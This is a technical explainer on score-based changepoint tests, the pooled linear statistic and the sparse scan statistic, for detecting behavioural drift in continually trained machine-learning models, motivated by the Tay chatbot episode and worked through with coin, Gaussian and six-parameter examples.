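# Detecting behavioural drift in a learning system with changepoint tests for concentrated and widespread change

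## What it means for a learning system to change

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics concerned with whether the process that produced a sequence of data changed partway through. Its methods date back to the 1950s, and people now apply them to factory output, network traffic, share prices and genetic data. The same question arises for machine-learning models, whose parameters are numbers that training adjusts to fit data. A model that continues training after release can end up behaving quite differently from the version its developers approved. A lasting change of this kind, whether sudden or gradual, is called drift.

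Drift is hard to test for because models have many parameters, and a change may affect only a few of them or most of them slightly. Adding up the evidence from ten thousand parameters can hide a change in three of them in the noise from the rest, while checking only the few with the strongest evidence can miss a change that is too small to detect in any one parameter. Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui (2021), in *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines*, therefore combine both kinds of test in what they call auto-test, which raises an alarm if either test detects a change. It rests on theory that Enikeeva and Harchaoui (2013) developed for a simpler problem in *High-dimensional change-point detection with sparse alternatives*.

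Liu and colleagues motivate their work with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Two days later, Microsoft's head of research apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Liu and colleagues read the episode as a language model that began acceptably and became undesirable because of what users fed it, and they argue that an automatic monitor could have alerted the engineers early.

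### Scores and Fisher information

The observations W₁, …, Wₙ arrive in order, like the words of a conversation. A model with parameters θ, a list of d numbers, gives each observation a probability given the ones before it. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole sequence, and training by maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes it largest. Much ordinary machine learning fits this description. Minimising squared error amounts to maximising a Gaussian likelihood, and training a language model to predict the next word maximises the log-probability of that word. If the model predicts a label Y from an input X, the likelihood uses the probability of Y given X.

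The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to θ. It has one component per parameter, and each component measures how fast the log-likelihood changes as that parameter increases.

A coin has one parameter θ, the probability of heads. The log-likelihood of a single toss is log θ for heads and log(1 − θ) for tails, so the score, its derivative, is 1/θ for heads and −1/(1 − θ) for tails. At θ = 0.5 these are +2 and −2, so the scores of a fair coin average zero. If the coin becomes biased and lands heads 60% of the time, but we still compute the score at θ = 0.5, the average score becomes 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The gradient at the old parameter value now points, on average, towards the new one, and we can see this without fitting a new model.

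The average score is zero for other models too, not just for coins. Probabilities add up to one whatever θ is, so the derivative of their total with respect to θ is zero, and that derivative is the average score. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020) base a monitoring method on this fact in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*. They show that for a broad class of models, and for small enough changes, the mean of the score changes if and only if the relation between inputs and outputs changes.

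How large a score must be to be surprising depends on the Fisher information, which is the variance of the score at the true parameter value. It also measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves there. For one coin toss it equals 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 11 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Information adds across independent tosses, so the summed score of 100 fair tosses has a standard deviation of √400 = 20. If the coin instead lands heads six times in ten, the expected total, still computed at θ = 0.5, is 40, or two standard deviations above zero. For a Gaussian measurement with mean θ and noise variance σ², the score is (x − θ)/σ² and the information is 1/σ², so noisier measurements carry less information.

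With d parameters, the Fisher information is a d × d matrix, and its off-diagonal entries can spread the effect of a change in a few parameters to other components of the raw score. Zhang and colleagues work through linear regression, where a change Δ in the coefficients shifts the mean score by the information matrix times Δ. If two inputs are correlated, a change in one coefficient shifts the score components of both, and one has to multiply the shift by the inverse matrix to recover which coefficient changed.

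In practice the starting value of θ is unknown too, so Liu and colleagues estimate one θ from the whole stretch of data. The total score is zero at that estimate because the gradient vanishes at a maximum, so the evidence of a change is in how much different parts of the data contribute to the total. Suppose 200 tosses give 50 heads in the first hundred and 60 in the second. The estimate is 0.55, at which the first hundred tosses contribute −20.2 to the score and the second hundred +20.2. Without a change, each contribution would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 14.

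### The two hypotheses

Let θₖ be the parameter value that generated the k-th of n observations. Under the null hypothesis, θₖ equals the same θ₀ for every k. Under the alternative, there is a changepoint τ between 1 and n − 1 such that θₖ = θ₀ for k ≤ τ and θₖ = θ₀ + Δ for k > τ, where Δ is nonzero. The analyst doesn't know θ₀, τ or Δ in advance. Liu and colleagues also state a narrower alternative, in which at most P of the d entries of Δ are nonzero and P is much smaller than d.

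Enikeeva and Harchaoui treat the case where each observation is a list of d numbers with independent Gaussian noise, and p of the d means jump at time τ. The score is then the observation minus its mean. This case is relevant to more complicated models because Liu and colleagues prove that, absent a change, the suitably scaled score of the data after a candidate changepoint behaves like a Gaussian vector when the number of observations n is large. However, their theorem holds d fixed while n grows, whereas Enikeeva and Harchaoui let d grow faster than n and have in mind sequences of about 100 observations with 1,000 components each. Results about what is detectable when d grows faster than n are therefore useful for designing a test for the fixed-d setting, but they don't prove that the test works there.

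A test computes a single number from the data, called a statistic, and signals a change when the statistic exceeds a threshold. Its false alarm rate is the probability of signalling a change when there is none, and its power is the probability of signalling a change that did occur. Raising the threshold lowers both. Power also depends on which change occurred, so Enikeeva and Harchaoui judge a test by its false alarm rate plus its highest probability of missing a change of a given size.

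Size here means signal strength, which is the squared change in units of noise, multiplied by an effective sample size of τ(n − τ)/n. Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, explain the effective sample size by noting that the difference between the averages before and after τ has variance n/(τ(n − τ)). In 200 tosses, the effective sample size is 50 for a change at the halfway point and 9.5 for a change after toss 190. In the coin example, with the change at the halfway point, the signal strength is about 2, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch the change roughly three times in ten even if the analyst knew where to look.

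A change to a model with d parameters is sparse if the number p of changed parameters is less than about √d, and dense if it is more. The boundary is there because one statistic detects weaker signals below it and another does above it. In a model with a million parameters, even a change to 5,000 of them, or 0.5%, is dense. For n observations, Liu, Gao and Samworth place the boundary more precisely at √(d log log 8n), which is about 1.5√d when n is a thousand.

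These hypotheses describe a single abrupt jump, but drift can take other forms. *CaDrift* (2026), a generator of artificial data streams, distinguishes abrupt change from gradual change, in which old and new patterns coexist for a while, and from incremental change, in which the data shift slightly at every step. Old patterns can also return. Zhang and colleagues object to the changepoint framing for this reason, calling its hypotheses well defined but restrictive. Their objection is fair as a description of the theory, but it is less serious in practice. When a parameter moves slowly from one value to another, the late data still differ from the early data, so a test for a jump can detect the change, although with less power and without a meaningful τ.

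### Data, parameters and behaviour

A change in the incoming data, a change in the model's parameters and a change in the system's visible behaviour are easy to confuse, and the terms used in the literature add to the confusion. Barboza (2026) objects in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of drift refer to the joint distribution of inputs and outputs without separating the parts of the process that might have changed. Zhang and colleagues do separate them, reserving "concept drift" for a change in the distribution of Y given X and calling a change in the distribution of X alone "covariate drift". In an example from *CaDrift*, a car detector trained only on sunny days encounters covariate drift when it first snows, because the images are new but what makes something a car hasn't changed.

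The combined test checks for change in θₖ, the parameters of the process that generated observation k. The weights on a company's server are only an estimate of these parameters. Anyone with two saved copies of the weights can see whether they differ, and in a system that keeps training they nearly always will. The test instead checks whether the parameter values that best fit the early data differ from those that best fit the late data by more than noise would explain. It can therefore detect a change even when a model's weights are frozen, if the world the model describes has changed.

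In principle, a change in inputs alone should not trigger an alarm, because it leaves the average score at zero. But it can change the spread of the scores, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may raise a statistic built from squared scores and cause false alarms. Their own statistic has this weakness because it measures scores against a covariance matrix fixed in advance from training data. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the scale from the monitored data on both sides of the candidate changepoint, which exactly cancels the effect of the inputs in a linear regression with known noise.

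The cancellation depends on the model being correct, which Liu and colleagues assume "for simplicity". If a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship and the inputs shift from the flat part of the curve to the steep part, the best-fitting line gets steeper although the curve hasn't changed. A change in the inputs then appears as a change in the parameters. All real models are wrong to some degree, so in practice an alarm means that one parameter setting no longer fits the whole record, and the cause still has to be found.

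For a model of text, a change in the inputs can also be a change in the parameters. Liu and colleagues imitated a learning chatbot by training a simple text model on the subtitles of two television seasons in a row, hoping to detect a turn from polite to rude dialogue. Because the model has to account for every word, its parameters also change when the subject of conversation changes. Their test that pools all parameters raised alarms for most pairs of seasons that did not differ in rudeness, but it may have been correctly detecting parameter changes.

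Parameters can also change without changing behaviour. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of customers, with default rates of 10% and 20%, and a model that predicts "no default" for anyone whose estimated risk is below 50%. If the two rates swap, the predictions and the overall error rate of 15% stay the same. A monitor that tracks errors would detect no change, but the score component for the first group's rate would become positive on average and the component for the second group's rate would become negative. Zhang and colleagues consider the ability to detect such changes a main advantage of scores over error rates. Someone who cares only about behaviour could consider these detections a nuisance.

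A system's behaviour can also become harmful without any change in its parameters, which is the more worrying case for safety. Neowin reported that users could tell the chatbot Tay to repeat their words, and that some of its hateful tweets came about that way. Those tweets required no learning, so a test confined to Tay's parameters could have found no change while the chatbot was publishing abuse. How much a parameter test reveals about behaviour therefore depends heavily on which quantities its operator monitors.

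### Stored data and running alarms

Changepoint problems are either offline or online. In an offline problem, the analyst examines a complete record. In an online problem, observations keep arriving and the analyst must decide after each one whether to raise an alarm. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how their aims differ. Offline work includes testing whether a change exists and estimating where it lies. Online work aims to declare a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare, so it needs other measures, such as the average run length (the expected time until a false alarm) and the detection delay.

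The combined test is formally offline. It fits one θ to all n stored observations, then tries every split of the record into a before and an after. Its guarantee covers one such examination. The test was nonetheless proposed for monitoring. *Gradient-Based Monitoring of Learning Machines*, Liu's talk at a workshop on deploying and monitoring machine-learning systems, presented it as a companion to an algorithm that learns from a continuous stream, and the early alarm imagined for Tay is an online alarm.

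Repeating the test does not close the gap by itself, because false alarms accumulate. An operator who ran it every hour on a fresh batch, with a 5% false alarm rate each time, would have about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day if the batches were independent. Recent changes are also a problem. In their supplementary simulations, Liu and colleagues try only changepoints between one tenth and nine tenths of the way through the record, because a very short segment makes the information matrix numerically unstable. With that restriction, a record of 10,000 conversations has no candidate changepoint among the latest thousand, where an operator watching a live chatbot would most want to look.

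## The linear statistic, which pools all parameters

Liu and colleagues build their linear statistic from a single fit of the model to all n observations. The scores sum to zero at the fitted value θ̂, so the sum after any candidate changepoint τ cancels the sum up to τ, and the statistic can be computed from the later scores alone. Their sum should be near zero if nothing changed, and further from zero if θ̂ is a compromise between old and new parameter values.

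### From the score to a statistic

Let S be the sum of the scores after τ, computed at θ̂. How far S strays from zero by chance depends on the Fisher information in both parts of the data. Let A be the information in the first τ observations and B the information in the rest, each being the negative second derivative of the log-likelihood at θ̂. If we knew the true θ and computed the late scores there, their sum would have variance B. But the late data helped to determine θ̂, which pulls S towards zero, so its variance is smaller:

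V = B − B(A + B)⁻¹B

This matrix is the partial information. With one parameter and the same information i in every observation, it equals i × τ(n − τ)/n, the information per observation times the effective sample size. The statistic for a given τ is then

Rₙ(τ) = SᵀV⁻¹S

With one parameter, the linear statistic is S²/V, the squared score divided by its variance. With more parameters, V⁻¹ also corrects for correlation between the components of the score, so evidence shared by two of them doesn't count twice.

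In the earlier example of 200 coin tosses, the first hundred gave 50 heads and the second gave 60. At τ = 100, S is 20.2 and V is 202, so Rₙ(100) is 2.02. A coin that never changed would give a value at least that large about 16% of the time, so this value is weak evidence of a change.

That calculation assumes someone chose the split at toss 100 in advance. When τ is unknown, the linear statistic is the largest value of Rₙ(τ) over all τ from 1 to n − 1. The τ that gives this value is a natural estimate of when the change happened. Searching many splits makes a large maximum more likely by chance, so the test needs a higher threshold, which Liu and colleagues set with a Bonferroni correction. The linear statistic is quadratic in the score, despite its name.

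### Why one fit is enough

The obvious way to look for a change at τ is to fit the model separately to the data before and after τ and compare the two estimates. The linear statistic approximates this comparison without fitting the model twice. The value that best fits the late data is about θ̂ + B⁻¹S, because the score S gives the direction of improvement and the inverse information B⁻¹ converts it into a distance. The value that best fits the early data is about θ̂ − A⁻¹S, so the two estimates differ by about (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹)S.

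A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ equals V⁻¹ by a matrix identity. A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ are each approximately the variance of one of the two estimates, so their sum is approximately the variance of the difference between the estimates. Rₙ(τ) is therefore roughly the square of that difference in units of its variance. In the coin example, A is 412 and B is 396, which gives an estimated difference of 0.100. The actual difference between the two proportions of heads is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

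A likelihood-ratio test compares the best log-likelihood achievable with one θ to the best with one θ before τ and another after it, so it requires a separate fit on each side of τ. With 1,000 observations and an unknown τ, that can mean almost 2,000 fits beyond the first. This is trivial for a coin, where the best fit is a proportion, but if each fit means training a model for an hour, the test would take nearly three months.

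Arnold, Voelkle and Brandmaier (2021), in *Score-Guided Structural Equation Model Trees*, measured how much computing time is saved when testing, as psychologists do, whether a model's parameters vary with something like age. This is a changepoint problem with people sorted by age instead of observations sorted by time. For a model with six parameters, 504 simulated people and one continuous variable to sort by, the likelihood-ratio method took about 35 seconds and the score-based method 0.2 seconds. With 1,008 people and five such variables, the likelihood-ratio method took over six minutes and the score-based method still took 0.2 seconds.

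The approximation reduced power only slightly in their simulations. When one parameter changed halfway through a sample of 1,008, the likelihood-ratio method detected the change 72.9% of the time and the closest score-based equivalent 72.1%. Arnold and colleagues add that the separate fits can become unstable when one group is small, a problem that a single fit to everyone avoids.

### The Gaussian mean

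The formula becomes much simpler in the Gaussian case that Enikeeva and Harchaoui study. With noise of variance 1, the score of an observation Xᵢ is Xᵢ − θ, and the best fit to the whole record is its average, X̄. Write X̄₁ for the average of the first τ observations and X̄₂ for the average of the rest. Summing the late scores gives

S = (n − τ)(X̄₂ − X̄)

The overall average is a weighted mixture of the two parts, so X̄₂ − X̄ equals (τ/n)(X̄₂ − X̄₁), and therefore

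S = [τ(n − τ)/n] (X̄₂ − X̄₁)

Each observation carries one unit of information about each mean, so V is τ(n − τ)/n times the identity matrix. Dividing by V cancels one of the two factors of τ(n − τ)/n in the squared score and leaves

Rₙ(τ) = [τ(n − τ)/n] ‖X̄₂ − X̄₁‖²

This is the effective sample size times the squared distance between the averages before and after τ. It has the same form as signal strength, with the observed averages in place of the true means.

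In this case the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, so the approximation in the previous subsection has no error, and the score test and the likelihood-ratio test are identical. *Detecting A Single Change-point*, a 2022 book chapter, shows this for a single mean by rewriting the likelihood-ratio statistic as the square of a scaled difference between the two averages, divided by the noise variance.

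In the Gaussian case, the squared distance is a sum over all d components, and each adds 1 on average even if nothing has changed. A real change at τ adds its signal strength to the average of Rₙ(τ). With 100 parameters, the no-change value is about 100, give or take 14, so a signal strength of 50 would stand out. With 10,000 parameters, it is about 10,000, give or take 141, and the same signal would not stand out. Enikeeva and Harchaoui subtract d and divide by √(2d), so that when nothing has changed, their version has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for any number of parameters.

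### The distribution when nothing has changed

The sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussian variables has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. When there is no change, Rₙ(τ) has exactly this distribution at any fixed τ for Gaussian means with known noise. Liu and colleagues prove that for other models it approaches this distribution as n grows, provided that τ stays at a fixed fraction of the record, such as one third.

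Their proof replaces θ̂ with the true value θ₀. When n is large, S is close to τ/n times the sum of the late scores minus (n − τ)/n times the sum of the early scores, all evaluated at θ₀. Each sum has many terms with mean zero, so a central limit theorem makes S approximately Gaussian. Its variance is τ(n − τ)/n times the information in one observation, and V approaches the same matrix. Dividing by V therefore makes Rₙ(τ) approximately the sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussian variables.

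The observations can be dependent if each new score averages zero given everything that came before and some regularity conditions hold. The scores of a correct model for sequences average zero in this way. Liu and colleagues list hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state drives the data, and stationary time-series models among the models that qualify.

The result requires that the model is correct, d stays fixed as n grows, τ stays away from both ends of the record, and the information matrix is invertible. A deployed learning system may meet none of these conditions, so the effects of violating them matter.

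#### A model that is wrong

V measures the curvature of the log-likelihood, but the test needs the variance of the score. The two are equal only if the model is correct. Liu and Harchaoui (2023), in *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance*, derive the effect of a mismatch on the estimate θ̂, and the same algebra applies to S. If H is the average curvature and G the variance of the score, the Gaussian numbers that go into the statistic have covariance H^(−1/2) G H^(−1/2) instead of the identity. The average of their summed squares is then the trace of that matrix instead of d. Liu and Harchaoui call this trace the effective dimension.

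*Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance* (2018) uses the example of a Gaussian model that assumes the wrong noise variance. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true one is 1.5, every value of Rₙ(τ) is 2.25 times as large as it should be. With one parameter and a fixed τ, a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate then gives 19%. With 100 parameters, the statistic averages 225 against a threshold of 124, and the test almost always raises a false alarm. If the true noise is smaller than the model assumes, Rₙ(τ) is too small and the test misses changes it should detect.

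A wrong model can also leave the scores correlated over time. If a text model does not account for topic, a long conversation about football pushes the same score components in the same direction for many words in a row. The sum of the scores then varies much more than V implies, even if the mix of topics is stable in the long run.

The remedy for both problems is to estimate the variance of the score from the data and use it in place of the curvature. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* (Hidalgo and Seo, 2011) does this for a closely related test, with a variance estimate that allows for correlation over time. This variance would be hard to estimate accurately for a large model, because it has as many entries as the information matrix and correlated data contain less independent evidence.

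#### Too many parameters

In a linear regression, the information matrix from τ observations has rank at most τ. If either side of the split has fewer observations than parameters, A or B has no inverse and the statistic is undefined. Problems start well before that point, because the theory relies on θ̂ being close to the true value. *A General Theory of Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Regions* (2014) explains that when a score test must first estimate many other parameters, those estimates stop converging to the true values and the score no longer has a simple limiting distribution. A changepoint test has this problem because it must estimate all d entries of θ before testing for a change.

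Liu and Harchaoui have a more encouraging result for finite samples. For a test of whether θ equals a known value, they show that the score statistic stays below a multiple of d with high probability once n exceeds a multiple of log d. Their corresponding guarantees for likelihood-ratio tests and tests based on the estimate itself require n to exceed a multiple of d log n. However, the score test has this advantage because it doesn't require estimating θ. The bound also contains unspecified constants, so it doesn't give a threshold.

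#### Changes near the ends

If only five observations follow τ, no central limit theorem applies to their sum, and B is a poor estimate of the information they carry. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, points out that the maximum over τ does not follow a standard distribution, because τ has no meaning when there is no change. Andrews also shows that tests of this kind have some power against every pattern of parameter change, including gradual drift.

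If the maximum is taken over the whole record, it grows without limit as n increases, though very slowly, even when nothing has changed. In Hidalgo and Seo's formulas, its leading term is 2 log log n, which is about 3.9 for a thousand observations and 5.3 for a million. The usual solution is to skip a fixed fraction of the record at each end, as Liu and colleagues do in their simulations. Hidalgo and Seo show that such a test gains no power against a change in roughly the last √n observations, however long the record becomes. They instead rescale the maximum so that it approaches a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values, and this lets them test almost the whole record.

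#### An information matrix without an inverse

The information matrix is singular when some combination of parameters has no effect on the likelihood. This happens easily in neural networks. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every input in the record, the weights leading into it have zero score and zero information, so the test cannot detect a change in them. More often the matrix is invertible but ill-conditioned, with its largest eigenvalue many times its smallest. Small errors in the score then become large errors in Rₙ(τ). Liu and colleagues attribute a very high false alarm rate in some of their time-series models to this problem. In those models, derivatives with respect to one group of parameters were much larger than those with respect to another.

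Another risk arises only in models with complicated likelihoods. The log-likelihood of the whole record curves downwards at θ̂, but θ̂ doesn't maximise the likelihood of either part alone, so the log-likelihood of one part can curve upwards in some direction. This could even make Rₙ(τ) negative. Many networks also never reach a maximum, because their developers stop training early or add a penalty on large weights. The total score is then not zero, and S contains a remainder unrelated to change. Liu and colleagues leave penalised training to future work.

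### Computing the statistic

Libraries such as PyTorch compute derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. One pass gives the whole score. The information matrix takes d more passes, each differentiating one component of the score to give one row. The direct method computes the matrix this way for each candidate τ and then inverts it, which takes a number of operations proportional to d³.

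The alternative computes V⁻¹S without inverting a matrix. Since V⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹, V⁻¹S is the sum of A⁻¹S and B⁻¹S, and each of these is the solution x of a system of linear equations such as Ax = S. The conjugate gradient algorithm solves such a system by improving a guess for x step by step, and each step uses A only through its product with a vector. Automatic differentiation can compute that product in one pass, by multiplying the score by the vector and differentiating the result. Specialists call A⁻¹S an inverse-Hessian-vector product, where the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives.

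In exact arithmetic the algorithm finishes in at most d steps, and it needs far fewer if the matrix is well-conditioned. Liu and colleagues compare the costs for n observations, where C is the cost per observation of one pass through the score and M the number of steps:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | n²dC + nd³ | nC + d² |
| Conjugate gradients | n²MC + ndC | nC + d² |

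The memory requirement is the same because Liu and colleagues' version of the second method still computes the full record's information matrix once and obtains products with B by subtraction. Differentiating the late scores instead would avoid this. When the observations are independent, the direct method can also update the score and the information from one τ to the next instead of recomputing them, and Liu and colleagues expect it to be more efficient if n is much larger than d.

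Liu and colleagues timed conjugate gradients and direct inversion on a single inverse-Hessian-vector product, not on the full test. For linear models, with 1,000 parameters in one set of runs and 10,000 observations in another, conjugate gradients needed fewer than d steps and was much faster. They also tested a small neural network with 45 inputs, 22 hidden units and 1,035 parameters. Its information matrix was ill-conditioned, and conjugate gradients usually ran to the set limit of 2d steps, taking about twice as long as direct inversion. They suggest that stopping earlier, with a less exact answer, could reduce the time.

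This is a disappointing result for a method meant for neural networks, although direct inversion becomes infeasible as networks grow. For a model with a billion parameters, the information matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. Conjugate gradients could still run without storing the matrix, but might need a very large number of steps if it is ill-conditioned. Each step requires a pass through the data, and the test would repeat the whole process for every candidate τ.

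A faster version of the statistic inverts one matrix, the information in the full record, and rescales it for each split τ. This works because V is close to τ(n − τ)/n² times that matrix when nothing has changed. Arnold and colleagues use this version, which helps to explain why their running time barely depended on the number of splits. It also avoids estimating a matrix from only a few observations when the split is near either end of the record. However, the scale no longer adapts to each side of the split, so a change in the inputs alone can make the statistic too large.

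Even one exact inverse is infeasible to compute for a language model. Researchers who study influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a model, need the same inverse-Hessian-vector products and already approximate them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes K-FAC, a method that treats each layer separately. The gradient of a layer's weights is a product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output, and K-FAC assumes that these two factors are independent. The layer's information matrix then splits into two much smaller matrices, one for each factor, and only these need to be inverted. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 280 trillion entries with two of 17 million each.

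*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces parts of language models back to the training data that produced them, uses EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that keeps its eigenvectors but re-estimates the eigenvalues from the data. The same approximation could make the linear statistic computable for a large model, but it would ignore correlations between layers. An operator could no longer rely on the chi-squared distribution to set the threshold, and would have to use simulation or resampling to estimate how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed.

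## The scan statistic, which searches for a few changed parameters

A signal strength of 50 is hard to detect among 10,000 parameters because the linear statistic adds up the noise from all of them. If we knew which three parameters could have changed, we could compute the statistic from those alone. Without a change, it would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so a signal of 50 would be unmistakable. The scan statistic is designed to provide this advantage when we don't know which parameters changed.

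For a set T of parameters, Liu and colleagues define the truncated statistic

Rₙ(τ, T) = S(T)ᵀ V(T)⁻¹ S(T)

Here S(T) contains the components of the late score S that belong to T, and V(T) is the block of the partial information V with rows and columns in T. The block must be extracted before it is inverted to give the score test for a change in T alone, because inverting all of V first would allow for changes in the other parameters too. For a single parameter, the truncated statistic is its squared score divided by its diagonal entry in V. When nothing has changed, Rₙ(τ, T) approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per member of T, under the same conditions as the linear statistic.

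### Three maxima

The analyst does not know which parameters changed (the subset T), how many changed, or when (τ), so the scan statistic maximizes over all three. For each τ and each size p, it finds the largest Rₙ(τ, T) over all subsets T of p parameters. It divides this maximum by a threshold Hₚ for that size, which makes different sizes comparable, then takes the largest ratio over sizes from 1 to P, and finally over τ. The test signals a change if the result exceeds 1.

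Adding a parameter to T never lowers Rₙ(τ, T), so without the thresholds the search would always pick a subset of size P. Among 100 independent parameters that haven't changed, the best single one typically gives a value of about 7, and the best ten together give about 43. A value of 20 would therefore be strong evidence of a change if it came from one parameter, but no evidence if it came from ten. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, which the next section explains.

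Liu and colleagues require P to be much smaller than d. In their experiments they set it to the square root of d, rounded down, which is about where changes stop being sparse. For a model with 101 parameters, P is 10. Enikeeva and Harchaoui instead let the subsets grow to all d components. The scan can still detect a change in more than P parameters. If 20 parameters change and P is 10, for example, the ten with the strongest evidence may be enough. Raising P takes more computation, but it doesn't make changes in small subsets harder to detect, because Liu and colleagues' Hₚ doesn't depend on P.

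### Sorting instead of searching

The innermost maximum takes the most computation. A model with 100 parameters has about 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets of size 10. A computer that checked a million subsets per second would need 200 days for one value of τ, and more than 500 years for a record of 1,000 observations.

When the components are independent, V is diagonal, and Rₙ(τ, T) is the sum of the squared scores in T, each divided by its own variance. The best subset of size p therefore consists of the p largest terms, so there is no need to search through subsets. Enikeeva and Harchaoui point out that sorting the squared components once for each τ gives the exact maximum for every size, in a number of steps proportional to nd log d. For 100 observations of 1,000 components each, that is around a million steps.

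The same idea works for some other statistics. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) describes a search for groups of images and network nodes with unusual activations. For a given set of images, the method ranks the nodes by how many of their p-values fall below a cutoff, and need only check the top one, the top two and so on. This reduces the number of subsets to check from 2ᴱ to E, where E is the number of nodes. The method then holds the nodes fixed and searches the images in the same way, alternating between the two. Each step finds the best subset given the other set, but the alternation can settle on a combination that isn't the best overall.

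Model parameters are usually correlated, so V has nonzero off-diagonal entries and the joint evidence from two parameters is no longer the sum of their separate evidence. Liu and colleagues still rank the parameters by squared score divided by the diagonal entry of V, take the top p as the subset of size p, and compute Rₙ(τ, T) for it with the correlations included. Because the ranking ignores correlation, this subset may not be the best one of its size.

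The shortcut can reduce the test's power, but it cannot cause extra false alarms if the thresholds allow for the full search, because the largest value among a few subsets is never higher than the largest among all of them. The scan also has a numerical advantage over the linear statistic, since it inverts blocks of at most P × P. The scan test worked fairly well even on the time-series models where the linear test had a very high false alarm rate.

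### An example with six parameters

Suppose a model has six parameters, and we test a single candidate changepoint. We scale the scores below so that every diagonal entry of V equals 1.

| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | −3.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Squared score | 0.16 | 10.24 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The square root of 6 rounds down to 2, so the scan covers six single parameters and 15 pairs. If the parameters are independent, the largest statistic for a single parameter is 10.24, for parameter 2, and the largest for a pair is 11.05, for parameters 2 and 4. For a 5% false alarm rate at one candidate changepoint, Liu and colleagues' formula gives thresholds of about 9.5 for one parameter and 15.8 for two. Dividing each statistic by its threshold gives 1.08 and 0.70. The first ratio exceeds 1, so the scan test signals a change based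 on parameter 2 alone. The linear statistic is the sum of all six squares, 12.15, which is just below its 5% threshold of 12.6.

Now suppose that the scores are the same but that parameters 2 and 5 have a correlation of 0.7 in V. For two parameters with scores a and b and correlation r, the truncated statistic is

(a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

For parameters 2 and 5 this is (10.24 + 0.09 − 1.34)/0.51, or 17.6. They are now the best pair by a wide margin and exceed the threshold for pairs, although parameter 5 has the weakest individual evidence of the six. If only parameter 2 had changed, the correlation would have shifted parameter 5's score to about −2.2. Its score stayed near zero, which suggests that parameter 5 also changed, in the direction that offsets this shift.

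Sorting puts parameter 5 last, so the shortcut never tries this pair. It still uses parameters 2 and 4, which give 11.05. The test still signals a change because of parameter 2, but it identifies only one changed parameter when the evidence supports two.

### How much the shortcut can lose

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any size p, the subset found by sorting falls short of the true maximum by at most

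2 (1/λ_min − 1/λ_max) ‖S‖²

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of V, and ‖S‖² is the sum of all d squared scores. If V is a multiple of the identity matrix, the bound is zero and sorting is exact.

In most other cases the bound is loose. In the example with correlation, the eigenvalues range from 0.3 to 1.7 and the bound is 67, but the shortcut loses 6.6. The bound is also positive for independent parameters measured on different scales, where sorting loses nothing. Rescaling the parameters so that V has ones on its diagonal removes this problem, because it changes neither the ranking nor the statistic.

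A more serious weakness is that ‖S‖² includes the noise in every parameter. With 10,000 parameters and a matrix with ones on the diagonal and eigenvalues between 0.5 and 2, noise alone makes the bound about 30,000, while the values the scan is meant to detect are in the tens. Liu and colleagues' proof also supports a tighter bound that includes only the scores in the two subsets being compared, which would help in large models.

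A more useful guarantee comes from research on regression. In *Submodular meets Spectral*, Das and Kempe (2011) study how to choose the k variables that together best predict another variable. They maximise a quantity with the same form as Rₙ(τ, T). The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Liu and colleagues' shortcut corresponds to choosing the k variables with the strongest individual correlations. Das and Kempe prove that this achieves at least a fraction λ_min/λ_max of the best possible value, where λ_min and λ_max are now the smallest and largest eigenvalues among all k × k blocks of the correlation matrix. In the example, the bound guarantees 18% of the best value and the shortcut achieves 63%. Unlike the first bound, this one doesn't get worse merely because the model has more parameters whose scores are only noise.

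Das and Kempe also analyse forward selection, which starts with the best single variable and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the total. In the example, it would choose parameter 2 and then parameter 5, which is the best pair. Das and Kempe's guarantee for forward selection is often stronger, and in their experiments such step-by-step methods often did very well even when the variables were highly correlated. Forward selection takes more computation because each step reconsiders every remaining parameter, but where that is practical, it would be a sensible replacement for sorting in the scan test. It can still fail when two changes nearly cancel in both scores, because then neither parameter improves the total much on its own.

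A more thorough search is possible when the variables can be ordered so that each depends directly only on its r nearest neighbours on either side. For such data, Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data*, simplify the statistic and then maximise it exactly over all subsets, in a number of steps proportional to d × 2ʳ instead of 2ᵈ. They use this method to look for faults in an industrial pump from sensors with strongly correlated readings. The method suits sensors along a pipe better than the weights of a neural network, which seldom have such an order.

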